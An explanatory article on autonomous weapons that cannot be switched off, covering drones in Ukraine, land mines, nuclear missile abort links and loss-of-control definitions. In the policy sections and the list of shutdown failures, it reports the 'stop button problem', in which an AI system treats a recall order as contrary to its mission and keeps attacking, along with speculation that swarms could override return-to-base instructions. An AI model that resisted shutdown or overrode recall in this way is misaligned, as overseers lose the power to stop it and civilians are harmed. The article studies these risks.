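# Autonomous weapons that cannot be shut off

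## The worry and the weapons it concerns

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Several armed forces own such weapons, mostly for shooting down incoming missiles or destroying radars. Some researchers and campaigners fear that states will build autonomous weapons that nobody can switch off, that these weapons will keep themselves supplied and grow in number, and that people will lose the power to end wars fought with them.

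The roboticist Noel Sharkey described one version of this worry in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* (2020). In his scenario, it is 2040, and thousands of autonomous tanks stand along Russia's border with Europe. A sensor fault makes one tank fire a missile that brings down an airliner. The other tanks advance as if a battle had begun, and NATO's autonomous weapons respond in less than ten seconds. Within three minutes, hundreds of jets are fighting over Russian and European cities. Leaders on both sides begin urgent talks, but jamming has cut every link to the weapons, so no order to stop can reach them. Twenty-two minutes after the airliner fell, the tanks are close to Helsinki, Kyiv and several other capitals.

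Sharkey offers this as one of many accidents that could happen, in support of a treaty against such weapons. The general fear behind stories of this kind rests on five premises:

1. States have reasons to field weapons without a usable off-switch, that is, without any means by which an authorised person can make a deployed weapon stop attacking.
2. Where an override exists (a human command that cancels or changes what the weapon is about to do), people may be too slow to use it, or the weapon's software may not obey it.
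3. Such weapons could keep going without human help, and multiply.
4. They would start, widen or prolong wars that nobody can end.
5. Rules and engineering will not prevent this.

The later sections test these in turn, though the argument does not depend equally on all of them. A military might leave out the off-switch on purpose or install one that fails in battle, and either would be enough to put a weapon beyond recall. In Sharkey's story, jamming took away control that nobody had chosen to give up. How long the danger lasts is a separate question. A drone with one hour of battery that does not respond to a recall order is a threat for an hour. For a war to outlast everyone's wish to fight it, the machines would have to find their own fuel, ammunition and replacements, or people would have to keep supplying them. Evidence for the modest fear of a catastrophic day or week therefore does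 not automatically support the much stronger fear of a war without end.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted in Klare, 2019, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*). A weapon can be uncrewed without meeting this definition. In September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles hit the Saudi oil sites at Abqaiq and Khurais and halved the country's crude oil output, but Sharkey thinks the drones were probably not fully autonomous, because each seems to have flown to coordinates that a person had entered beforehand. The definition also does not require anything like a mind. Sharkey is writing about computer-controlled tanks, aircraft, ships and submarines, and he explicitly sets aside the self-aware robots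 of films.

Three kinds of drone look alike from the ground but differ in who or what finds the targets and decides to attack them. With a remotely piloted drone, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, people do both. A crew at a ground station watches through the aircraft's cameras, steers it over a satellite link and releases each missile. If the link fails, the aircraft follows a preset route and does not attack.

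Other drones guide themselves only in their last seconds. Ukrainian units fit small attack drones with a module called the TFL-1. The pilot flies towards a vehicle and marks it on the screen, and the software then steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, even if jamming has cut the radio link. This falls short of an autonomous weapon because a person chose the target, and in principle it is not new. Klare points out that many air-to-air and air-to-ground missiles already home in on targets that people have selected, but cannot loiter and look for others. But once the link has gone, the pilot has no off-switch, and cannot call the drone back after noticing a child beside the vehicle.

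The Israeli Harpy drone searches for its own targets. It can circle over an area for several hours, listening for radar signals. Its software sorts them into friendly and hostile, and the drone dives onto a hostile radar and explodes. The people who launch it choose the area and the type of target, but nobody picks the particular radar. Sharkey notes that the attack also rests on the assumption that the radar is connected to an anti-aircraft installation.

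Specialists often describe these differences by the position of the human relative to a "loop" of finding, deciding and firing. A person *in the loop* must approve each attack, as the Reaper's crew does. A person *on the loop* can only cancel an attack that the weapon will otherwise carry out. The Phalanx, an American gun that protects ships, can work this way, firing automatically at incoming missiles and aircraft while, according to Klare, operators are always present to take over. A person *out of the loop* can neither approve nor cancel an attack, as with those who launch the original fire-and-forget version of the Harpy.

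These positions are less stable than the terms suggest. Sharkey observes that a person who launches a swarm of hundreds of drones becomes "at best an observer who could abort the attack", and only while the communication links work. Jamming can therefore move someone from on the loop to out of it without any change to the weapon. A military could also arrange this shift in advance. Klare describes drones with standing orders to fire at their own discretion if they lose contact with their controllers. A ministry's promise to keep a human on the loop therefore means little unless the ministry also explains what the weapon does when the link fails.

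Experts also disagree on how many autonomous weapons exist. Klare wrote in 2019 that few weapons in service had all the characteristics of an autonomous weapon, and he treated the Harpy as one of the rare exceptions. Sharkey leaves out the Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome missile defence and similar systems because they are local and defensive, do not target people, and need a human to switch them on in an emergency, though he admits that the distinction is a fine one. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a philosophical paper with a definition close to the Pentagon's, reports that Britain, Israel and Norway were already deploying such weapons. Read literally, that definition covers a Phalanx in automatic mode, because it selects and engages targets by itself once someone activates it. But a Phalanx is also fairly easy to stop, since its operators are on the same ship, so a weapon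 can be autonomous without being the kind that people fear.

It is also disputed whether autonomous weapons have already pursued and attacked people. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) says they "may" have been used in combat for the first time, citing a 2021 report to the UN Security Council on the war in Libya. That report says combat drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter, pursued and attacked supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The "or" leaves it unclear whether any Kargu-2 picked its own target. There have since been reports of autonomous strikes in the war in Ukraine.

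### From fiction to advocacy

Novelists described this fear long before anyone could build the machines. In Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), the United Nations side is close to losing a war with the Soviet Union when it releases small bladed robots that attack anything warm. Its soldiers wear a wrist tab whose radiation keeps the robots away. Within six years the robots have destroyed the Soviet forces, and they repair and redesign themselves in underground factories that no person oversees. The newer models pass for human beings, and the tabs have no effect on them. By the end they are carrying bombs meant for other robots, so the fighting seems likely to continue without either of the original sides.

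Dick returned to the idea in "Autofac" (1955), one of the earliest stories about machines that replicate themselves. Its machines are factories rather than weapons. They keep making goods after a war, using up the world's remaining resources, and the survivors cannot stop them. In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible*, published as a book in 1964, the machines are not intelligent. A spaceship's crew lands on a planet where swarms of tiny, simple machines have beaten every larger competitor. The swarms descend from equipment that alien visitors left behind, and the crew's heaviest weapons cannot wipe them out.

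The organised campaign against autonomous weapons began with different concerns. Sharkey and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and it later joined other groups in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. On 28 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (2015), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology, issued an open letter at an international AI conference. In it, the institute warned against a military AI arms race and called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The institute later counted 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from researchers in AI and robotics.

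The Future of Life Institute's introductory web page, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, has the clearest statement about the off-switch. It says these weapons would be "designed to be extremely difficult to simply 'turn off'" so that an enemy could not thwart them, and that humans could plausibly lose control as a result. The page is undated, but it cites a poll from a 2015 conference, and a blog reposted its opening in February 2018 as *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), so it first appeared between those dates.

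The sentence on the institute's page differs from the fiction in two ways. It gives a motive for building such weapons, which is that an enemy might find the owner's off switch. It also does not depend on advanced machine intelligence. The institute says the risk exists even with narrow AI, meaning software that does one kind of task, and grows as the systems improve. But the page names no weapon that anyone has designed this way, and its account of the danger omits self-repair and self-copying. Those ideas came from Dick and Lem, and the policy literature covers them much less than it covers jamming, speed and software faults.

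### Who takes it seriously, and who calls it a distraction

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) raises a worry similar to that of Sharkey and the institute. It comments on the draft text that states are discussing under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty's members work on autonomous weapons by consensus and met again in Geneva in 2026. The paper objects that the draft takes human control for granted, and it warns of the "stop button problem", in which an AI system resists shutdown because shutdown would interfere with its mission. In its hypothetical example, commanders try to recall a unit as a crisis eases, but the system treats the recall as contrary to its objective to "defend at all costs" and continues.

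Klare (2024), in *The Killer Robots Are Here. It's Time to Be Worried*, goes further. He expects the weapons in a swarm to communicate with one another and arrive at tactics that no one programmed, which computer scientists call emergent behaviour. Designers would supposedly program the swarm to return to base if it lost contact with its supervisors, but Klare asks whether it might override that instruction and keep fighting, perhaps to the point of nuclear escalation. He does not explain how it would do so, and says that such behaviour is almost impossible to predict.

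The same article includes a more sober warning from people who want these weapons. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, urged the military in 2021 to adopt AI quickly. It also cautioned that unchecked use of autonomous weapons around the world could lead to unintended escalation, partly because nobody has tested how opposing systems would interact. This supports the premise that the weapons could start and widen wars, but not the idea that they would multiply.

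Klare complains that all this is missing from the public debate, because one side argues that the weapons cannot tell combatants from civilians and the other replies that engineers can make them comply with the law. He overstates the neglect, since Sharkey, a founder of the campaign, had written about runaway clashes between machines four years earlier.

*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* makes the opposite complaint, that futuristic scenarios do damage when they shape the rules. They draw attention away from the ethical and legal problems of weapons that exist or soon will, and they let governments make promises that require no change. The British government said it had no plans to develop or acquire autonomous weapons, but its definition required features such as "understanding" and "intent", which no current or foreseeable system has. Article 36,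 a disarmament group, pointed out that a statement like this could look progressive without restricting anything.

These critics want lawmakers to address harm to civilians. Klare notes that in recent wars, fighters have put weapons on ordinary pickup trucks and covered them with tarpaulins. An experienced soldier might tell such a truck from a farmer's, but Klare doubts that a machine could. A weapon that mistakes one for the other can kill a family even if its off-switch works. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also sets out a humanitarian argument for autonomy. If more precise and consistent machines killed fewer innocent people than weapons under human control do, restricting them would be hard to defend. It adds that the unpredictability of present AI systems counts against this argument.

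The objection that this worry distracts lawmakers is strong against definitions that only imaginary weapons could meet. It is a weaker reason to drop the subject, because an off-switch may still fail even if lawmakers should look at other problems first. The objection also has little force against the Future of Life Institute's current treaty position, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people, ban those that are highly unpredictable or beyond meaningful human control, and regulate the rest. The ban on weapons that target people would apply whether or not someone could turn them off.

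## What it means for a weapon to be impossible to switch off

People call a weapon impossible to switch off in at least six situations, and a remedy for one may not help in the others.

1. Nobody built a way to stop it. A land mine has no radio receiver, so its owner cannot send it an order. It lies in the ground until someone steps on it, digs it up or blows it up.

2. A way to stop it exists, but the command cannot reach the weapon. A Ukrainian drone with the TFL-1 module is in this position once jamming has cut its radio link.

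3. The command arrives too late. In 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, point out. A safety driver sat at the wheel with a working brake but pressed it only after the car had hit her.

4. The command arrives, but the software does not obey. The cause may be as dull as a frozen program. The more alarming possibility is software that works against the order, and the evidence for that comes from tests of general-purpose AI, not of weapons. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and not a probability,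 and found that much of the evidence came from artificial settings.

5. So many units exist that some always continue. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). If Poland laid them all and clearance teams later found 98 in every 100, about 300,000 would still be in the ground.

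6. Stopping is possible, but the owner cannot afford it. Imagine a warship whose Phalanx gun is firing at incoming missiles when an officer realises that it may also hit a friendly aircraft. The officer can turn the gun off, but then a missile may sink the ship. Whole societies could end up in a similar position. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) counts it as a loss of control when people have depended on AI systems for so long that they cannot collectively decide to shut them off.

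The jammed link, the software that does not follow a shutdown command and the leftover units are engineering problems. Someone with access to the weapon could measure them, and better equipment could reduce them. The officer on the warship has a switch that works but may not dare to use it. That is a military problem, and for a government it would be a political one.

The other two conditions are partly technical and partly a matter of human choice. A mine has no receiver because people chose to build it that way, and designers of newer weapons may make the same choice because an enemy could jam or imitate a stop signal. A stop order can come too late because the weapon is fast or because a government requires a general to approve the order first. Even if inspectors confirm that a weapon's radio works, they cannot test whether a government under attack would use it.

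### The five steps of a stop command

A stop command works only if five things happen in order. Someone notices that the weapon is doing harm or that the reason for using it no longer applies. Someone with authority decides to stop it. An operator sends the order, and it reaches the weapon. The weapon authenticates the order by checking that it comes from the owner and not an enemy. The weapon then executes the order and stops attacking.

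Suppose, purely for illustration, that these steps succeed with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98. The chance that the whole sequence works is their product:

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.82

Almost one in five attempts to switch off the weapon fails, although no single step fails more than one time in ten. If jamming cuts the sending step's chance of success from 0.99 to 0.60, the overall chance of success falls to about 0.50.

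With these invented numbers, people cause most of the failures in quiet conditions. Noticing and deciding both succeed about 86% of the time, so even flawless equipment would raise the total only from 82% to 86%. Under jamming, the equipment becomes the weaker part, because sending, authenticating and executing all succeed only 58% of the time. A manufacturer could report excellent test results for its stop button without showing that anyone would press it or that it would work in a war.

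A shutdown order can also come too late even if all five steps succeed, because their delays add up. If noticing takes six seconds, deciding takes ten and the other three steps take one in total, the weapon stops after 17 seconds. In Sharkey's imagined war, NATO's weapons respond in less than ten seconds.

A shutdown mechanism that is reliable for a single drone can still fail to stop a whole swarm. If 1,000 drones receive a valid shutdown order and each has a 98% chance of executing it, about 20 will remain active on average. How much harm those drones could do depends on what they carry. If failures are independent, the chance that all 1,000 stop is 0.98^1000, or about one in 600 million. For even odds of stopping them all, each drone would need to shut down about 99.93% of the time when ordered.

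### Failures that share a cause

Multiplying the five figures gives the correct overall probability only if each one is the chance that its step succeeds *given that the earlier steps have succeeded*. Testing each step separately on a quiet range may produce different figures, because in a war one event can disrupt several steps at once.

An operator watching through a drone's camera, for example, may depend on one radio link both to see what the drone is doing and to send it orders. A jammer that blocks the orders could then also cut off the video. If the chance of noticing falls from 0.90 to 0.50 and the chance of sending falls to 0.60, the stop command works about 28% of the time, not the 50% calculated earlier.

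Repeating the order may not help either, because a jammer that blocked the first transmission may still be running during the next ones. If each transmission had an independent 60% chance of getting through, at least one of three would arrive about 94% of the time. If the same jammer can block all three, the chance stays near 60%.

Aircraft designers know this problem well. Chin and colleagues cite the loss of Air France Flight 447, which began when ice crystals temporarily obstructed its airspeed sensors. The aircraft carried three sensors in case one failed, but all three were flying through the same ice.

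The swarm calculation has the same weakness. Suppose all 1,000 drones run identical software, and there is a 2% chance that some condition on the day makes this software ignore stop orders. The average number of drones that stay active is still 20, but the actual number is always either zero, on 98 days out of 100, or 1,000. The drones also share their operators. With the figures above, there is about one chance in seven that nobody notices the problem or decides to act, in which case the whole swarm continues however good its software is.

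### Seconds, minutes and hours

A weapon should not count as impossible to switch off merely because nobody can recall it, since that definition would include every bullet. People do not campaign against bullets for this reason, because a bullet goes where someone aimed it and is harmless within seconds.

A homing torpedo is a harder case because it searches for ships by sound and may find a different ship from the one its crew intended. Many torpedoes trail a thin wire through which the submarine can steer them or abort the attack. If the wire breaks, the torpedo carries on with its own sonar, which puts it in the same position as the jammed Ukrainian drone. But it runs out of fuel or battery power, usually in well under an hour, and the crew can at least choose to fire it where there are no other ships.

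The original version of the Harpy drone comes closer to what people fear, because nobody can recall it after launch. If two governments agreed a ceasefire twenty minutes after a launch, a Harpy could still destroy a radar later that afternoon. The drone homes in on the radar's signal, so the crew could protect themselves by keeping the radar switched off, but they would have to do without it until the drone came down.

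These cases suggest that the definition needs to include a length of time. A weapon is impossible to switch off for as long as it can attack and no authorised person can reliably stop it. That period is a few seconds for a bullet, some minutes for a torpedo with a broken wire, and several hours for a Harpy.

Engineers are already extending the time uncrewed machines can spend away from people. Klare describes *Sea Hunter*, a 132-foot ship that the US Navy and the Pentagon's research agency launched in 2016 to track submarines for months with no crew on board. By early 2019 it had sailed from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back. *Sea Hunter* only reports what it finds to human operators, but Klare thinks later vessels of this type may attack submarines on their own. If such a vessel lost contact with its base, it could be dangerous for months.

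### Land mines

Land mines last much longer than that. An ordinary mine needs no fuel or link to its owner, and it explodes when something presses on it or pulls its tripwire. Many mines stay live in the ground for decades after a conflict, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *So viele Opfer durch Landminen wie seit 2020 nicht mehr* (2026).

The 2026 edition of *Landmine Monitor*, an annual report by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded at least 6,929 casualties in 2025, the most since 2020. Of these, 1,955 people died, 4,930 were injured and the fate of 44 is unknown (The Insider, *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет*, 2026). The Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reported 6,279 casualties in 2024. About 84% of the victims in 2025 were civilians, and half of the civilians whose age was known were children. The true numbers are probably higher, because many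 countries underreport casualties.

These totals include shells and bombs that failed to explode and recently laid mines, so they do not measure persistence alone. Myanmar had the most casualties, 1,891, but the government and its opponents there are still laying mines. Syria is better evidence of persistence. The Assad government fell in December 2024, and in the following year casualties rose by more than half, to 1,602, as people returned to their homes and fields. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, a co-author of the 2026 edition, called this "a post-war crisis" in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

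Armies have already laid huge numbers of mines, which they cannot switch off and which go on killing people after the war ends. But mines have only some of the features that people fear in autonomous weapons. They do not move, so people who know where a minefield is can fence it off and walk around it. They do not multiply, so each mine that explodes or is removed leaves one fewer. They also do not identify targets, since a soldier and a child set them off in the same way, so on a strict reading they are not autonomous weapons. Weapons can also outlast a war without prolonging it. Mines in Syria still kill farmers, but they do not hold territory or obey a side that refuses to surrender.

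Mines spread because people make and lay them. The National reports that Ukraine has been producing mines with 3D printers and dropping them from drones, and that Finland plans to start making a million mines in 2028. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have all left the treaty that bans antipersonnel mines, citing the threat from Russia. Teams can clear a minefield, but the work is slow and expensive. At least 65 countries and other areas have known or suspected contamination, and clearance teams declared less land safe in 2025 than in 2024. A state that fears invasion also has a reason to leave its own mines in place, so clearance can become a political problem as well as an engineering one.

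### Losing a weapon and losing control

Researchers who study AI in general have a similar difficulty with the phrase "loss of control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two official definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report describes systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The research group Apollo Research searched the AI literature, and then defence, aviation and nuclear safety, for a definition that policymakers could act on, and found none (*The Loss of Control Playbook*, 2025).

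Chin and colleagues criticize writers for discussing loss of control without first defining control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They say this requires four things: the ability to set and change goals; a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to cope with disturbances; and parts whose goals fit those of the whole.

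The six conditions fit this scheme quite well. A missing mechanism, a jammed link and a late order are all failures to intervene. Software that works against an order has a goal that conflicts with its owner's. Leftover units are a capacity problem, and Chin and colleagues give the similar example of a missile defence that can shoot down any one missile but not 1,000 at once. An owner who would lose too much by stopping is unable to change goals.

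On this definition, a commander who launches a Harpy does not lose control just by giving up the power to recall it, because the drone is still doing what the commander wants. The commander loses control when a ceasefire changes the commander's goal and the drone continues with the old one. Under the EU's wording, the commander loses control at launch, because the commander cannot shut the weapon down after that, though it is odd to speak of "losing" an ability that the weapon never offered.

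Chin and colleagues also insist that control depends on who is exercising it and at what level. A commander may be unable to stop one drone while the government can still end the war by holding back its other forces and negotiating. Conversely, a government might have a working off switch for every weapon it owns but be too afraid of its enemy to use any of them.

Chin and colleagues define loss of control so broadly that it includes a delivery driver stealing the parcels, and they accept that such losses have existed for a long time. Their definition helps explain how control fails, but it is too broad to show which failures deserve a treaty. They also argue that nobody ever has absolute control. A requirement for "human control" over a weapon is therefore empty until someone specifies how reliably and quickly the stop command must work, and what interference it must withstand.

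Apollo Research's scale is more useful for comparing dangers. Uuk and colleagues summarise it as combining severity with persistence, meaning how hard the consequences are to interrupt. A Harpy that destroys one radar after a ceasefire would be a "deviation", low in both severity and persistence. Sharkey's war would be a "bounded" loss of control if it killed huge numbers of people but the machines soon ran out of fuel and ammunition. Only a war that nobody could ever end would be a "strict" loss of control, which *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes as maximally severe and permanent. Land mines are hard to place on this scale because each explosion harms few people but the danger lasts for decades. Small harms can also add up to a severe one. In Myanmar, for example, almost two-thirds of the townships now have some contamination.

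## Why a military might leave out the off-switch

A stop command has to travel from a person to a weapon, and in wartime an enemy can block, trace or imitate it. Some weapons also operate where radio does not reach. These are reasonable concerns, and together they make up the military case against an off-switch.

The simplest reason is that an enemy can jam the stop command. A radio receiver has to pick out its owner's signal from everything else on the same frequency, and a jammer fills that frequency with noise. Distance usually favours the jammer, because a signal weakens with the square of distance. If a drone is 10 km from its operator and 1 km from a jammer of equal power, the noise reaches it 100 times more strongly than the stop command. Operators can hop between frequencies or use directional antennas, but the command is less likely to get through as the drone nears the enemy, when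 the operator may most need to call it off.

A transmission also gives away the sender's position. Receivers in two places can each measure the direction it comes from, and the sender is where the two lines cross. Robert Marks, an engineer who favours developing autonomous weapons, warns in Mind Matters' *Why we can’t just ban killer robots* that an enemy could use control signals to find and destroy both the weapon and its control centre. A weapon that only listens for a stop command does not reveal its position this way, but it cannot send video or confirm that it has stopped. Jammers also give away their position when they transmit, and some drones can home in on them, according to StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026).

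Seawater absorbs most radio waves within a few metres, so operators usually communicate with submerged vehicles by sound. Sound carries little data and travels only about 1.5 km a second in water. A stop command to an uncrewed submarine 30 km away would take 20 seconds to arrive, and any enemy sonar nearby could detect it. Underground, rock and damp soil weaken radio signals, so a robot searching a cave for fighters may lose contact soon after it enters.

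A military might leave out the off-switch because an enemy who could forge a valid stop command could disarm a whole fleet in the middle of a battle. Jamming can only block a genuine stop command, which leaves the weapon attacking. The Future of Life Institute had forgery in mind when it warned about the off-switch, and the same concern had shaped the design of nuclear missiles decades earlier.

### Missiles that nobody can recall

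When American forces test a ballistic missile, a safety officer on the ground can blow it up if it flies off course. This command-destruct system consists of explosives on the missile's body and a receiver that sets them off. Operational nuclear missiles reportedly have no such system. Allen and Levin (2024) write in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* that nobody can recall or deactivate one after launch. They say officials chose this because they feared that hostile radio signals could disable the missiles in flight.

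According to the writer Eric Schlosser, General Thomas Power objected that a recall device would let enemy agents "dud" the weapon. Power was an early head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the Air Force's bombers and missiles. In Schlosser's account, the command refused to put the explosives used on test missiles on operational ones, in case the Soviet Union found a way to detonate them all in mid-flight. Power's stated worry was sabotage, but deterrence gives governments another reason to make a launch irrevocable.

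The refusal is hard to reconcile with a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make every effort to destroy or render harmless any weapon of theirs that went astray. The physicist Sherman Frankel pointed out in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) that neither side could keep this promise after a mistaken launch without a way to destroy a missile in flight. He searched Air Force and contractors' archives and questioned former officials, but found no official study of the idea.

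Frankel proposed a system to fill the gap. Radar, satellites or sensors at the silo would detect the launch, and a control centre would check whether anyone had authorised it. Only people with the authority to launch could order the missile's destruction. Satellites would relay the order, and Frankel calculated that a transmitter of about 12 watts would be enough. The missile had to be destroyed where both sides could observe it, so its owner would tell the target country where and when to look. Quietly disarming the warhead would be cheaper, but the target country would still see it coming on radar and might retaliate.

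Most of the paper answers Power's objection. The stop command would be a random string of 32 ones and zeros that matched a string inside the missile. There are about 4.3 billion such strings. A computer could broadcast them all in seconds, so the missile would limit the number of attempts. With 100 attempts, an enemy would have about one chance in 43 million of guessing correctly. The missile's crew would regularly change the code and send the new one to the control centre, encrypted with a random key that the two sites already shared, so an eavesdropper would learn nothing from the message.

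Spies could still steal the destruct codes. Frankel suggested splitting each code between several sites, but he conceded that nothing could reduce the risk of espionage to zero. His last safeguard was a "disable code", which the control centre could send after a deliberate launch to make the missile ignore every later destruct order, genuine or stolen. Nobody could reverse this by radio, so leaders who sent the code could no longer change their minds. Frankel's system protects against an unauthorised launch and, if leaders have kept the destruct link open, against one they ordered because of a false alarm. It offers much less protection to leaders who launch deliberately and then regret it.

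Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they were extremely uncomfortable with the idea, mainly because extra parts might make the missiles less reliable. They disliked permissive action links even more. These are electronic locks that prevent a crew from firing a nuclear weapon without a code, and American naval weapons still did not have them in 1990. Another objection was that a president who could abort a missile might launch one as a bluff. Frankel thought this unrealistic, but he accepted that his system would make a country's threat to fire before incoming missiles landed more credible. Its leaders would gain about 20 minutes to find out whether the attack was real.

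The idea has been revived several times but not adopted. In 2001 the former senator Sam Nunn proposed self-destruct devices on the missiles of the United States, Russia and other countries, arguing that they would be cheaper and more effective than missile defence against an accidental launch (reported in Cole 2001). Allen and Levin want an abort link in Sentinel, the programme to replace America's land-based missiles. They argue that engineers can now secure a radio channel far better than in Power's day, and that a missile could receive an abort command for most of its flight, except briefly when hot gas around the re-entering warhead blocks radio. Their case assumes that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics, which a spy might try to do.

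### How jamming changed the drones in Ukraine

Nuclear missiles have no recall because of an attack that might happen, but in Ukraine jamming happens every day. Many of the attack drones there are first-person-view (FPV) quadcopters, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew them for six months in 2024 and 2025, found them "highly susceptible to electronic-warfare jamming". In his essay, *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he writes that they often lost contact with their pilots before they could hit anything.

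By mid-2024 Russia was using drones controlled through a thin trailing optical fibre instead of by radio. Radio jamming doesn't affect the fibre, and the pilot can call off the attack until impact unless the fibre breaks. An off-switch that survives jamming is therefore possible, but it has become expensive. The price of a 50 km spool of fibre has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, according to the Kyiv Independent, while a complete radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350.

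The other response is terminal guidance, which modules like the TFL-1 provide. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. It found that autonomous navigation raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Units that had needed eight or nine drones per target often needed only one or two. One company sells the module for $50 to $100.

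These figures depend heavily on the starting point. In 2024 a Ukrainian official put the hit rate of manually flown drones at 30 to 50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. The difference affects whether guidance is worth buying. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Ukraine’s AI Drones Aren’t a Breakthrough Yet*, a soldier named Dmytro said in 2025 that he would rather have three standard drones than one with AI on board. If each standard drone hits 15% of the time, three have a 39% chance of at least one hit, much worse than one guided drone that hits 75% of the time. If each hits 40% of the time, three have a 78% chance, slightly better than the guided drone. But this calculation assumes that the drones fail independently, and one jammer could bring down all three.

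His complaint about price also dates from an early stage. In March 2025 only about 0.5% of the drones that Ukraine bought had AI guidance, though the CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of that year's purchases to have it (Breaking Defense (2025)). That June the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* noted that such drones still needed an operator to identify targets or retrain the software. By November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of guidance systems and installed some in thousands of drones, according to Telegraph India's *‘No way without AI’*. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe (2026)) reports that large-scale use began in 2025 on short-range quadcopters and in 2026 on larger fixed-wing drones, which attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

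Terminal guidance leaves the off-switch in place, since the pilot can still break off the attack if the link survives. But the drone can now complete the attack without the link, so its owner has less reason to pay for a better one, or for any link at all.

### Have drones already chosen their own targets?

Russia appears to have taken that further step with the V2U drone, which has been in combat since February 2025. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drones. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties.

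The most detailed case concerns another model, the Molniya. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported on 24 August that software alone had guided the drone that killed them. The evidence, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises, came from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. About six drones flew together. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they gave off no radio signal. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The minicomputer in the fatal drone was unencrypted, so investigators could see the terrain pictures it used for navigation and the kinds of object its software was trained to attack.

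This evidence is fairly strong, but it all comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. An operator apparently made part of the decision by programming the drone to fly to the petrol station, where the software was supposed to pick an exact target, such as a propane tank. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The software therefore did not choose the people it killed. But if the investigators are right about the missing antenna, nobody could have called the drone back.

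Ukraine may have done something similar earlier. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says ten quadcopters in a "Terminator" mode flew to an area near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, cut their communications and attacked whatever they found. Piloted drones sent to look afterwards found a few dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal (2026), but nobody has published video of the attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the government has not confirmed the test and officially uses no weapons that select and engage targets without a person. A Ukrainian drone officer told reporters that his regiment does not use them. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said Ukraine is testing drones that choose their own targets in occupied Crimea.

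When states met in Geneva in November 2026 to discuss rules, news reports still disagreed about whether weapons that choose targets and kill by themselves were already in use. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, a story from the American network NPR, said that people still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, and quoted a warning that such weapons were only months away. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, cited the New York Times and said that they were already on battlefields. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* cited activists who said that armed drones had struck targets independently in a few cases, but that no military had introduced such weapons widely.

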